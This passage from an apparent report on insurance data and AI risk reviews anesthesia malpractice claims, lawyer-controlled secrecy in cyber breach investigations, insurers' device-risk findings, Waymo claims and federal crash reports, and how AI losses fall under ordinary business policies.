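Trout and colleagues cite the project as a model for AI insurance. They write that anesthesia killed 1 patient in 10,000 in the 1970s and 1 in 100,000 two decades later, and that the share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. They say many people consider the project and similar work by insurers a major cause of the decline in deaths.

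Cheney gives the same 56% figure, and 31% for the early 1990s. But these are shares of claims, not rates of injury. Suppose insurers close 100 claims, 56 of them for death or brain damage. If that number stays the same while claims for lesser injuries rise from 44 to 119, the share falls to 32% without anesthesia becoming any safer. Cheney says the claims can't show whether severe injuries became less common, because the project doesn't know how many anesthetics the insured doctors gave.

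Insurers' costs suggest that severe injuries under anesthesia became less common. A national study in the 1970s found that anesthesia produced about 3.5% of malpractice claims and 11% of their cost. By 1989, at the large insurer St. Paul, anesthesia still produced 3.5% of claims but only 3.6% of the cost, according to *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989). The average anesthesia claim had once cost about three times as much as other claims, but now cost roughly the same.

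The tenfold fall in deaths is more doubtful. *Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002) collected 23 published estimates of anesthesia-related mortality, which ranged from 1 in 1,388 anesthetics to 1 in 85,708. Some studies counted only deaths during the operation, while others followed patients for up to 30 days or until they left the hospital. Lagasse also examined two hospital networks where anesthesiologists reviewed every death that occurred within two days of a procedure. From 1992 to 1999, errors by anesthesia staff contributed to 14 deaths in 184,472 anesthetics, or about 1 in 13,000, which is close to the rate usually quoted for the 1970s.

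Deaths may still have fallen. Keenan and colleagues' hospital had 14 deaths due solely to anesthesia, about 1 in 12,000 anesthetics. In Lagasse's data, anesthesia staff made a major contribution to four deaths, about 1 in 46,000. The closest comparison available therefore suggests a fourfold improvement, but it depends on very few deaths at different hospitals and on definitions that don't quite match.

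The monitors probably account for some of the improvement. Cheney found that inadequate ventilation and, to a lesser extent, misplaced tubes became less common among the claims for severe injuries. Difficulty inserting the tube, which monitors would not be expected to prevent, stayed about as common. Better training or safer drugs alone would not explain as well why the problems that monitors detect declined the most.

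Islam and Auerbach report that a randomized trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no reduction in deaths or complications. The trial could hardly have settled whether oximetry prevents deaths from anesthesia, because if anesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, each half of the trial would have had about one such death.

*ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) cites falling premiums as further proof, including a 66% drop at Harvard between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn led the committee that wrote Harvard's standards. But premiums can fall for other reasons. Insurers gave some of the discounts in return for a promise to use the monitors, and the main state-backed insurer in Massachusetts expected to cut its 1991 rates by 20% to 25% for doctors in every specialty.

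Separating the project's effect from that of the monitors is even harder, because the monitors were already spreading. In early 1987 Pierce expected manufacturers to have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country by the end of 1988. Cheney argues that the project's claims were the only substantial national evidence at the time, not that the ASA would have had no standards without the project. The dates support this role, which is much smaller than the one Trout and colleagues describe.

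### Injuries that never became claims

The lack of a denominator also limited what researchers could learn about new hazards. Claims involving children often gave no clear reason why the heart had stopped. To find the reasons, researchers needed hospitals to report cases whether or not anyone sued, so in 1994 the project helped set up a separate registry. By 1999, the registry had reports from 63 institutions of nearly 300 cardiac arrests in more than a million anesthetics, and researchers could calculate a rate of 2.7 arrests per 10,000 anesthetics for 1994 to 1997.

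Many injured patients and their families never make a claim. Lagasse asked the two hospital networks how many of the 14 deaths had led to legal action within a year, counting even a letter announcing a claim. Other anesthesiologists had found errors in all 14 cases, but 11 of them, or 79%, had led to no legal action in that time. Some families may have sued later, and 14 deaths are too few for a precise estimate. But death is an obvious and serious harm, so families presumably have more reason to pursue it than a lesser injury.

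Counting only the three deaths that led to legal action would have given a rate of about 1 in 61,000 anesthetics instead of 1 in 13,000. Lagasse suspects that a similarly incomplete count explains an even lower figure, 1 in 200,000, that helped give anesthesia its reputation for safety. That figure may have come from a study that used accidents reported to Harvard's insurer and counted only deaths during operations on fairly healthy patients.

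## Cyber insurance and the secrecy of breach investigations

Anesthesiologists could learn a lot from malpractice files because the files were so detailed. Cyber insurers usually have much less detailed records. They have sold cover against hacking, data theft and online fraud for roughly two decades, but after a break-in they often learn how the attackers got in only by phone, if at all.

Insurers' lack of data on cyber risk became expensive in 2020, when they lost heavily on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a company's files and demand payment. An underwriter who overhauled one insurer's approach to the risk later admitted that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data." Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who interviewed the underwriter for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), blame much of this lack of data on the way lawyers manage breach investigations.

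### Why a lawyer takes the first call

A company that suspects a breach often calls a lawyer before anyone else. Cyber policies commonly come with a hotline number, and according to one investigator, many of these numbers go straight to a law firm without involving the insurer. The lawyer, sometimes called a breach coach, then runs the whole response, including hiring a forensic firm, deciding what it will examine, and dealing with regulators and the insurer. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018. Outside lawyers directed 49% of investigations at the security company CrowdStrike in 2020.

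Few of these lawyers are technical experts. They are in charge largely because they may be able to keep the findings secret if customers sue. Two American legal rules make this possible:

- Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts whom the lawyer needs in order to give it.
- Work-product immunity protects documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

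Plaintiffs can usually still get raw evidence such as server logs, but they most want the forensic report, because it explains what the logs mean and which security measures failed. An insurer would also learn the most from that report.

Courts have trouble applying these rules because a breach investigation has several purposes. The company needs legal advice, but it also needs to get the attackers out and stop them from coming back. Judges have to decide which of these purposes the report was written for.

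The most influential ruling concerned Capital One, a bank that lost personal data on 100 million customers in a 2019 breach. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired a law firm, and together they hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction and send its report to them first. A federal court still ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the threat of a lawsuit. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and dozens of the bank's technical employees had received the report.

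Other courts have reached different results on similar facts:

| Company and year of ruling | Could it keep the findings secret? | Facts that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Yes | It ran one investigation for its lawyers and a separate one for the payment card companies. |
| Experian, 2017 | Yes | The report went to outside lawyers, and the company's own response team got a redacted version. |
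| Capital One, 2020 | No | It already employed the investigators and shared the report widely. |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | No | The report gave security advice, and the firm shared it with its technical staff and the FBI. |
| Marriott, 2021 | Yes | IBM's work for the lawyers was distinct from its earlier work for the company. |
| Rutter's, 2021 | No | The investigators worked alongside the company's technical staff and reported to it directly. |

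After these cases, a cautious lawyer would hire investigators new to the company's network, withhold their report from the people who run it, and keep advice on preventing another breach out of the report. Marriott kept its report secret even though it contained such advice, but a lawyer could not count on another judge to rule the same way.

### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and to investigators from 65% of the forensic firms with similar ties. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check.

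None of the 23 lawyers always asked for a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said that investigators wrote a report in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and in at most 25% now.

The researchers acknowledge that interviews like these can't establish exactly how common a practice is. Investigators may also resent lawyers who control their work. But the lawyers described the practice themselves, and they had little reason to exaggerate it.

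When investigators do write a report, lawyers shape it. One lawyer forbids adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations, because if investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes three, anyone who sues after the next breach can cite the other six.

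Secrecy can also make the investigation worse. Investigators who are new to a network must learn how it works while an attack may still be under way. Some must send every request for information through the lawyers, and evidence can disappear while they wait. Many lawyers said that a spoken briefing gives the client enough guidance. That seems doubtful for long-term repairs, since the employees who heard the briefing may leave. One investigator also pointed out that a briefing is no use for passing on a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block.

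The written reports are also a biased sample. Lawyers are more willing to allow a written report when a company had good defenses and was breached anyway, and least willing when its security was terrible. An insurer that collected every report would therefore have few records of the failures it most needed to understand. The anesthesia files had the opposite bias, because most were cases that had gone badly wrong.

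### What the insurer gets

Forensic firms almost never give insurers anything in writing, even though insurers often pay for the work. Instead, lawyers answer insurers' factual questions by phone. A broker told the researchers that lawyers sometimes showed insurers slides but refused to let them keep copies or take screenshots. One insurer compared the calls to a "game of telephone," because the facts passed through several people who hadn't done the investigation.

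The lawyers' main argument is that showing the report to an insurer might forfeit its legal protection. Courts generally let a company share privileged material with a liability insurer that is defending it against a lawsuit, because the two have a common interest. As of early 2023, no court had squarely decided whether this applies to a cyber insurer when nobody has sued yet. Some lawyers gave the simpler reason that the insurer might use the findings to refuse the claim or raise the premium.

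Insurers mostly put up with this secrecy. If customers sue the breached company, the insurer pays for the defense and any settlement, so it also loses money if a damaging report gets out. It may lose business if it demands more information than its competitors do. Some insurers wouldn't know what to do with a forensic report. Underwriters, who decide whom to cover and at what price, wanted the reports more than claims staff did.

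Some insurers were trying to get more information from their customers. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigation report, and got it. Another had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over all such reports, but was not yet promoting it. A third waited until it had paid claims before discussing the breaches with customers, hoping they would then speak more freely. They often still held back, even though insurers sometimes refused to renew their policies as a result.

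The secrecy covers far more incidents than reach court. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), an American cyber insurer's analysis of its own claims, 6% of ransomware claims and 4% of data breach claims from 2023 and 2024 led to a class action. But a lawyer can't tell on the first day which incidents will lead to one, and a class action can take years and cost a great deal.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would protect documents from any breach response, whether or not a lawyer ran it, and would still apply if companies shared the documents with insurers. Because the privilege could help negligent companies hide their mistakes, they would also require companies to preserve and disclose specific forensic evidence. The payment card industry already has a version of this duty, which requires a certified investigator to examine a breach involving card data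 and share the results with the industry's standards council. AI failures may be less embarrassing than breaches, but companies that expect lawsuits over them would have the same reason not to write things down.

### Attempts to pool the data

According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2021), cyber insurers lack the many years of premium, exposure and claims records that exist for most other property and casualty insurance. Insurers have tried several times to make up for this by agreeing on what data to record and combining their records.

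In 2018 ACORD, which sets data standards for insurers, released a standard for data breach cover developed with the insurer Beazley and the broker Aon, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2018). A common set of questions makes insurers' records easier to combine, but somebody still has to collect the records.

Verisk offered to do that. Its product description, *Cyber Data Exchange* (2020), lists the fields an early-warning system should have, including the attacker's way in, the type of attacker, what they compromised, several dates, and the amounts paid and reserved. Insurers can see only summaries, and only of the types of data they contribute, which discourages them from using others' data without sharing their own. But the field for the attacker's way in is useful only if the insurer knows how the attacker got in, and the lawyers' phone calls often don't establish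 that.

In June 2021, seven large insurers founded CyberAcuView to pool data and expertise on cyber attacks. The founders, AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, The Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers, own all of the company, according to Carrier Management (2021). Because these insurers compete with one another, the company works under antitrust review. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a similar shared database for AI incidents.

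In 2023, CyberAcuView launched a loss index with Perils, a Zurich company that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes. CyberAcuView collects figures from US insurers, and the two companies jointly estimate the industry's total loss. The index covers incidents that hit more than one insurer and more than one policyholder and cost the industry over $500 million (Carrier Management, 2023). Subscribers to a Perils website get the estimates and quarterly updates, according to Life Insurance International. The index is meant to attract investors who will share the risk of a huge cyber event. They need to know how much an event cost, but a total doesn't show which weakness the attackers used. The threshold is also very high for a warning. At-Bay's average ransomware claim in 2025 cost $508,000, so a single event would have to cause nearly 1,000 such claims to reach it.

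Regulators collect data from many more insurers but in less detail. US insurers report their cyber premiums and the number of first-party and third-party claims, and the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) gives market-wide results. These returns can show that claims are rising, as they did in 2024, but they don't record the causes.

State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data attackers may have taken, and often a state official. The notices don't have to say much about how the attackers got in, and many ransomware attacks don't trigger them. State attorneys general post notices online, and according to At-Bay, law firms often first hear of a breach there and begin looking for clients. So publishing the notices helps produce the lawsuits that make companies secretive. A regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that usually nobody has written a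 forensic report, so the regulator now asks only halfheartedly whether one exists.

A federal law passed in 2022 goes further for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It requires them to describe the weaknesses attackers exploited and the defenses in place, and reporting doesn't forfeit legal privilege. But the reports go to the Department of Homeland Security, and the law has no provision for getting the information to insurers. The reports also can't include details that a company chose not to investigate.

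In March 2026 the Geneva Association (2026), a think tank for the insurance industry, was still recommending better data sharing.

### Why insurers keep what they know

Besides the obstacles lawyers create, an insurer that learns something useful can make money by keeping it private. Suppose 1,000 companies want cyber cover and 100 of them use a risky device. Claim frequency is 5% for those 100 and 1% for the others, and every claim costs $200,000. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart must charge an average of $2,800 to cover its expected losses. A competitor that knows about the device can charge the safer companies $2,000 and the others $10,000. The safer companies move to the competitor, leaving the first insurer with customers who each pay $2,800 and cost it $10,000 on average.

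An insurer that knows more than its competitors would lose that advantage if it shared its records. At-Bay publishes most of its claim frequencies as an index, with 2021 set at 100, so readers can follow the trend without learning the actual rate, which a competitor would need to set prices.

Car insurers also compete, but they send their records to HLDI. Every car insurer already knows which model it is covering, whereas a cyber insurer has to work to find out what equipment its customers use, and sharing the results gives competitors the benefit of that work. Competition can also push insurers to ignore what they know. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that skeptics of insurers as private regulators cite cases where insurers underpriced risks to gain market share. Trout and colleagues expect private claims data to lose its value quickly in AI because the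 technology changes so fast. If so, insurers would give up less by pooling their data, but the pooled data would also go out of date sooner.

### Which devices lead to claims

Some insurers learn from claims without a forensic report. They scan customers' internet connections from outside and record the visible equipment, much as HLDI uses VINs to identify vehicles. They later compare the claims of companies with different equipment.

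Much of this work concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), which let employees reach the office network from elsewhere. Companies often run the VPN on their own internet-facing device, and attackers who find a flaw in the device can get into the network. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* reports that businesses using Cisco or Citrix VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those where At-Bay detected no VPN. Businesses with any on-premises VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer an attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none.

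The study drew on about 40,000 US customers from January 2024 to March 2025 and allowed for how common each product was, according to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave*. TechRadar also gives 5.8 times for SonicWall and 5.5 times for a Palo Alto Networks product. (It puts the data at more than 100,000 policy-years, which 40,000 customers could hardly produce in fifteen months with one policy each, so that total may cover a longer period.)

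Part of the difference may come from company size. At-Bay's 2024 ransomware claims were about 5.5 times as frequent among its largest customers as among those with less than $25 million in revenue, and large companies are probably more likely to run their own VPN devices. Unless At-Bay compared companies of similar size, some of the risk it attributes to Cisco and Citrix comes from company size. Businesses with outdated devices may also neglect other parts of their security.

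At-Bay also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells security monitoring. In its 2026 report, At-Bay says that no customer of its monitoring service had a claim for an attack by Akira, the criminal group behind more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025. That result can't be judged without knowing how many of those customers used the devices that Akira attacked. At-Bay also found that every business that Akira attacked but failed to encrypt had round-the-clock monitoring, but this doesn't show how many monitored businesses Akira did encrypt.

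Still, a competing insurer, Coalition, reached a similar conclusion about Cisco. In its 2023 claims data, businesses using Cisco's ASA security device were nearly five times as likely to have a claim, and users of Fortinet devices were twice as likely. Coalition also sells security services, but both companies pay the claims, so they lose money if they are wrong about which devices are dangerous.

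Insurers' results are hard to combine. Insurance Journal reports that 58% of Coalition's claims in 2024 began with devices at the edge of the network. At-Bay traced only 24% of all its 2025 cyber claims to remote access, but 87% of its ransomware claims. Coalition's figure probably covers only ransomware claims. A pool with shared definitions would make clear which claims each figure covers.

### Whether the warnings came early

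None of these published findings clearly came before the attacks were public knowledge. Coalition published its figures on the ASA in 2024, a month after the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Akira had extorted $42 million from more than 250 victims, in many cases by exploiting two flaws in Cisco products. One of the flaws and its fix had been public since 2020, according to TechTarget's *Coalition* (2024).

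Coalition may have had useful information sooner. Businesses with an exposed ASA already had about 2.5 times the usual claim frequency in 2021 and 2022, before anyone had observed Akira. Coalition scans its customers for these devices, so it could have warned them privately, but other insurers' customers would not have received those warnings.

At-Bay published its full account of the 2025 SonicWall attacks in April 2026, nine months after the campaign began. It had worried about VPN devices on customers' premises since mid-2023, but it first saw strong evidence in July 2025 that criminals were deliberately targeting one make. Claims from Akira attacks more than quadrupled between the first and second halves of 2025, and 86% of Akira's attacks hit businesses with a SonicWall device.

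If the SonicWall figure in At-Bay's earlier VPN study comes entirely from claims up to March 2025, the product already looked risky at least three months before the campaign. But TechRadar's article on the study mentions the surge in Akira attacks, so the public learned of the finding after the surge had begun. The study also ranked Cisco and Citrix as more dangerous than SonicWall. A business that switched from Cisco to SonicWall because of the ranking would have moved to the device that Akira was attacking. The broader advice to stop running on-premises VPN devices would have served it better.

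The campaign also shows why it matters how often someone checks the data. At-Bay's ransomware claim frequency more than doubled from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, then fell back to its first-quarter level in the fourth. Over the whole year it was only about 2% higher than in 2024, so an annual return to regulators would have shown almost nothing unusual.

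## Insurance claims and crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are much better documented than computer breaches. Their operator knows which software each car is running and how far it has driven, and federal rules require it to report crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has also worked with an insurer to compare claims against its cars with claims against human drivers. Researchers can therefore directly compare Waymo's claims data with its mandatory incident reports, which cover the same AI system.

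### Claims against Waymo

In 2023 Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared liability claims from crashes. Waymo supplied the claims against its own cars in San Francisco and the Phoenix area, along with the cars' mileage. Swiss Re supplied claims against private cars from the same zip codes and estimated how many miles those cars were driven.

Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims in 3.8 million miles without a human behind the wheel. Its cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). That is three claims over the whole distance, where human drivers would have had about twelve. The lack of injury claims was weak evidence of safety. If Waymo's cars averaged one injury claim every two million miles, they would have had about a 15% chance of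 driving 3.8 million miles without any.

A second study followed in 2024, covering 25.3 million miles and adding Los Angeles and Austin. Its human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, according to Waymo (2024). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results for two groups of human drivers:

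| Waymo's claim frequency compared with | Property damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | −88% | −92% |
| Human drivers in the latest generation of cars | −86% | −90% |

The second comparison is fairer, because the first gives Waymo's software some credit that belongs to automatic brakes and other newer equipment.

Both results are based on very few Waymo claims. Human drivers would have had about 82 property damage claims in 25.3 million miles at the first study's rate, so an 88% reduction means Waymo had about ten. Chance can change a count that small considerably, so the true reduction could be roughly 78% to 94%. Waymo does well even at the bottom of that range, but ten claims are too few to learn much about the different ways its cars fail.

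*Initial Indications* warns that the estimate of human mileage may be inaccurate. Such an error could change the size of the reduction but is very unlikely to account for all of it, because the human drivers would have to have driven about eight times as far as Swiss Re estimated.

Late claims are a more serious concern. Waymo drove about 85% of the 25.3 million miles after the period of the first study, so most people its cars might have injured had had little more than a year to make a claim.

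### Why the studies used claims

Police reports were the obvious alternative, but the police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so anyone using the reports has to estimate how many are missing. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a comparison over 7.1 million Waymo miles that corrected for the missing crashes and for types of road and vehicle. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

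Claims also partly reflect fault. When a human driver runs into a Waymo that has stopped at a red light, a police database lists the crash as involving a Waymo, but the human's insurer normally pays. Waymo therefore treats liability claims as a proxy for crashes that its cars caused.

The proxy can overstate a company's fault, because people can demand money from a company that did nothing wrong and some open claims will close without payment. Leaving out open claims would understate it, because the most recent miles would look almost free of crashes. Like HLDI's records, the proxy can also miss rear-end crashes that follow needless braking.

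Waymo supplied half of the data and uses the results to promote its service, so independent evidence is valuable. IIHS used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 instead of claims. TechSpot reports that over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. This is smaller than the reduction in claims, but the crash figures include crashes that the other driver caused, so the two results are compatible.

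Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles by February 2026, nearly eight times the distance in the second study. At the same claim frequency, they would have had about 80 property damage claims, enough for a much more precise estimate.

Most insurers can't make that estimate for themselves. HLDI's pool covers only personal vehicles, and a single operator holds the best records on driverless ones. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wanted credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members priced automated miles differently. In September 2026 Waymo agreed to work with Allianz Partners on fleet insurance, claims handling and safety research in Germany (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European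 robotaxi rollout*). That may give one more insurer a close view of the claims, but it doesn't pool claims data across insurers.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It covers crashes involving driverless cars or cars that steer and brake for a driver who must keep watching the road, but only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash.

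A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The driverless car doesn't have to hit anything itself. If its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other cars, the operator has to report that too. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- Operators have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to a hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag opened, or a vehicle needed towing.
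- They have until the 15th of the following month to report other crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Cheaper crashes also count if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from news reports, complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits, even if the company hasn't checked them. So if Waymo first learns of a crash from an injured cyclist's claim, it must tell NHTSA within five days. As long as operators obey the order, claims can therefore give very little warning before these reports. The penalty for disobeying can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, whereas companies face no fine for failing to report to a voluntary AI incident database.

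The 2025 amendment relaxed several requirements. Companies previously had one day to report some crashes, according to Mondaq. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring scheduled updates from companies with nothing new to add, and generally let one company report a crash for all the companies involved. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version leaves out some crashes and does little about companies that underreport.

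The largest gap in the crash data is exposure, meaning how many vehicles each company operates and how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose either figure, so the agency's totals can't show whose cars have the highest crash rate. IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only by combining the reports with mileage data from elsewhere.

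Even the crash counts are unreliable for partly automated cars. Private owners drive most of these cars, and a manufacturer whose cars can't transmit crash data may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data can look worse because it knows about more of its crashes. Insurers would learn of many of these unreported crashes when owners file claims, but they often wouldn't know whether the automated system was on.

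Both kinds of record have strengths when a driverless taxi crashes:

| | Liability claims | Federal crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the record | Someone demands payment | The operator learns of a crash that meets the criteria |
| Delay | Days to years after the crash | Five days after notice if serious, otherwise about two to six weeks |
| Coverage | Mostly crashes that someone blames on the operator | Crashes regardless of fault |
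| Exposure | Mileage, if the operator shares it | None required |
| Cause | Whatever the adjuster finds out | A written account, sometimes incomplete |
| Access | The operator and its insurers | The public, with some details removed |

The written account is more useful to investigators than the TREAD Act's quarterly counts. But the company can ask NHTSA to keep the account confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. These are the details outsiders would most need to connect several crashes to one fault.

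The order works quickly when there is an injury. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency opened an investigation the same month. Even a family that hired a lawyer immediately would have had trouble filing a claim that fast, and a pattern of claims would have taken longer still.

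### Passing stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo approached a school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other drivers had to stop and wait. The Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down its other side. It hit nobody, so there was no injury or damage to claim for, and the crash-reporting order didn't apply either.

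NHTSA learned from the news that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. The Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of the incident that month, Michigan Public (2025) reports, and the agency opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. The agency took this mileage as a reason to look for unreported cases, although its analysts had earlier treated the large number of Firestone tires as a reason not to investigate.

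The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. The buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm. In a letter that November, the district counted 19 violations by Waymos since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The earliest footage dated from August, weeks before anyone searched it for Waymos.

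According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its engineers also investigated an increase in such incidents in October and traced it to a software release dated August 20. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and direct the car to move. An insurer could not have identified this cause from a claim file without Waymo's help.

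Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The recall came after the repair because Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely. Eight weeks passed between the first incident Waymo identified and the end of the repair, far less time than Hyundai and Kia needed to release their anti-theft update.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That can be true despite the problem that led to the recall, because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of city driving and most illegal passings end harmlessly.

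If a car hit a child in one of every 1,000 passings, Austin would see one such injury about every 13 years at 1.5 passings a week. At the claim frequency in the second Swiss Re study, Waymo's whole fleet would have had a little under one property damage claim a week, none of them connected with school buses. An insurer watching those claims would have had no reason to worry until a child was hurt, and a single injury claim would barely have changed the average.

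### After the fix

Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that it had updated its software. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which didn't reach the whole fleet until November 17. But the total had risen to 24 by mid-January, including a violation on January 12, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

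That case had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, reports that the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's tendency to move out of a bus's way would not have prevented this. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

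A raw count of violations doesn't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encountered. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

The August release probably can't explain all the earlier cases either. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations going back to May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), but Waymo reported that the behavior appeared only with the new software. Either the release made an older problem worse or the cars had more than one fault. Camera footage could show the dangerous behavior but not which explanation was correct.

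In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is worrying, but it doesn't prove the fix had no effect, because nearly a year had passed since then, compared with about three months between the faulty release and the fix. Even a less frequent problem could have produced more incidents over the longer period.

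## AI losses under ordinary business insurance

Few insurers know as much about their customers' AI as Waymo knows about its cars. An insurer that covers an accounting firm or a furniture store often doesn't know whether the customer uses AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants. CSIS reports that their answers mostly reflected opinion rather than data, partly because insurers asked customers little about AI before selling them a policy.

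Ordinary business policies usually neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers treat an AI loss like any other, an arrangement known as silent coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the situation twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI liability, and that worries about insuring it will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. If this is right, insurers already hold records of many AI losses, but those records are mixed in with other claims and not labeled as AI losses.

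### One false statement under four policies

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that checks the background of building contractors. In April the chatbot tells several property managers that a roofing firm is under investigation for fraud, which is false. The roofer loses three contracts worth $900,000 and sues the chatbot company, which forwards the lawsuit to its insurers. (There are real cases of AI defamation. CSIS mentions a $110 million claim against Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results. That is the amount demanded, not a payment.)

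The loss could fit any of four policies, and none of the plausible cause codes mentions AI:

| Policy | Why the loss might belong there | Plausible cause code |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | The company sold its customers wrong information | Professional error |
| General liability | A false statement hurt another firm's reputation | Personal and advertising injury |
| Media liability | The company published a defamatory statement | Defamation |
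| Cyber | An attacker planted the false story in a source the chatbot read | Security failure |

In a January list of loss scenarios, the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) puts wrong AI advice to clients under professional liability. Cyber insurance is the least likely to cover the roofer's lawsuit. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, cyber policies generally cover events such as data breaches and typically don't cover defamation or financial losses from hallucinations. A cyber policy could apply if someone had tampered with the chatbot's sources.

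The chatbot company may well notify all its insurers, since it can't be sure which will pay. If two of them share the cost, one false statement by the chatbot could appear in pooled claims data as two claims with different causes.

Even a careful adjuster has little reason to record that AI was involved, because under silent coverage the insurer owes the same amount whether a chatbot or an employee caused the loss. AI's part in a loss can also be hard to determine. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes over blame among model developers, data providers, the firms that install the system and the people who use it.

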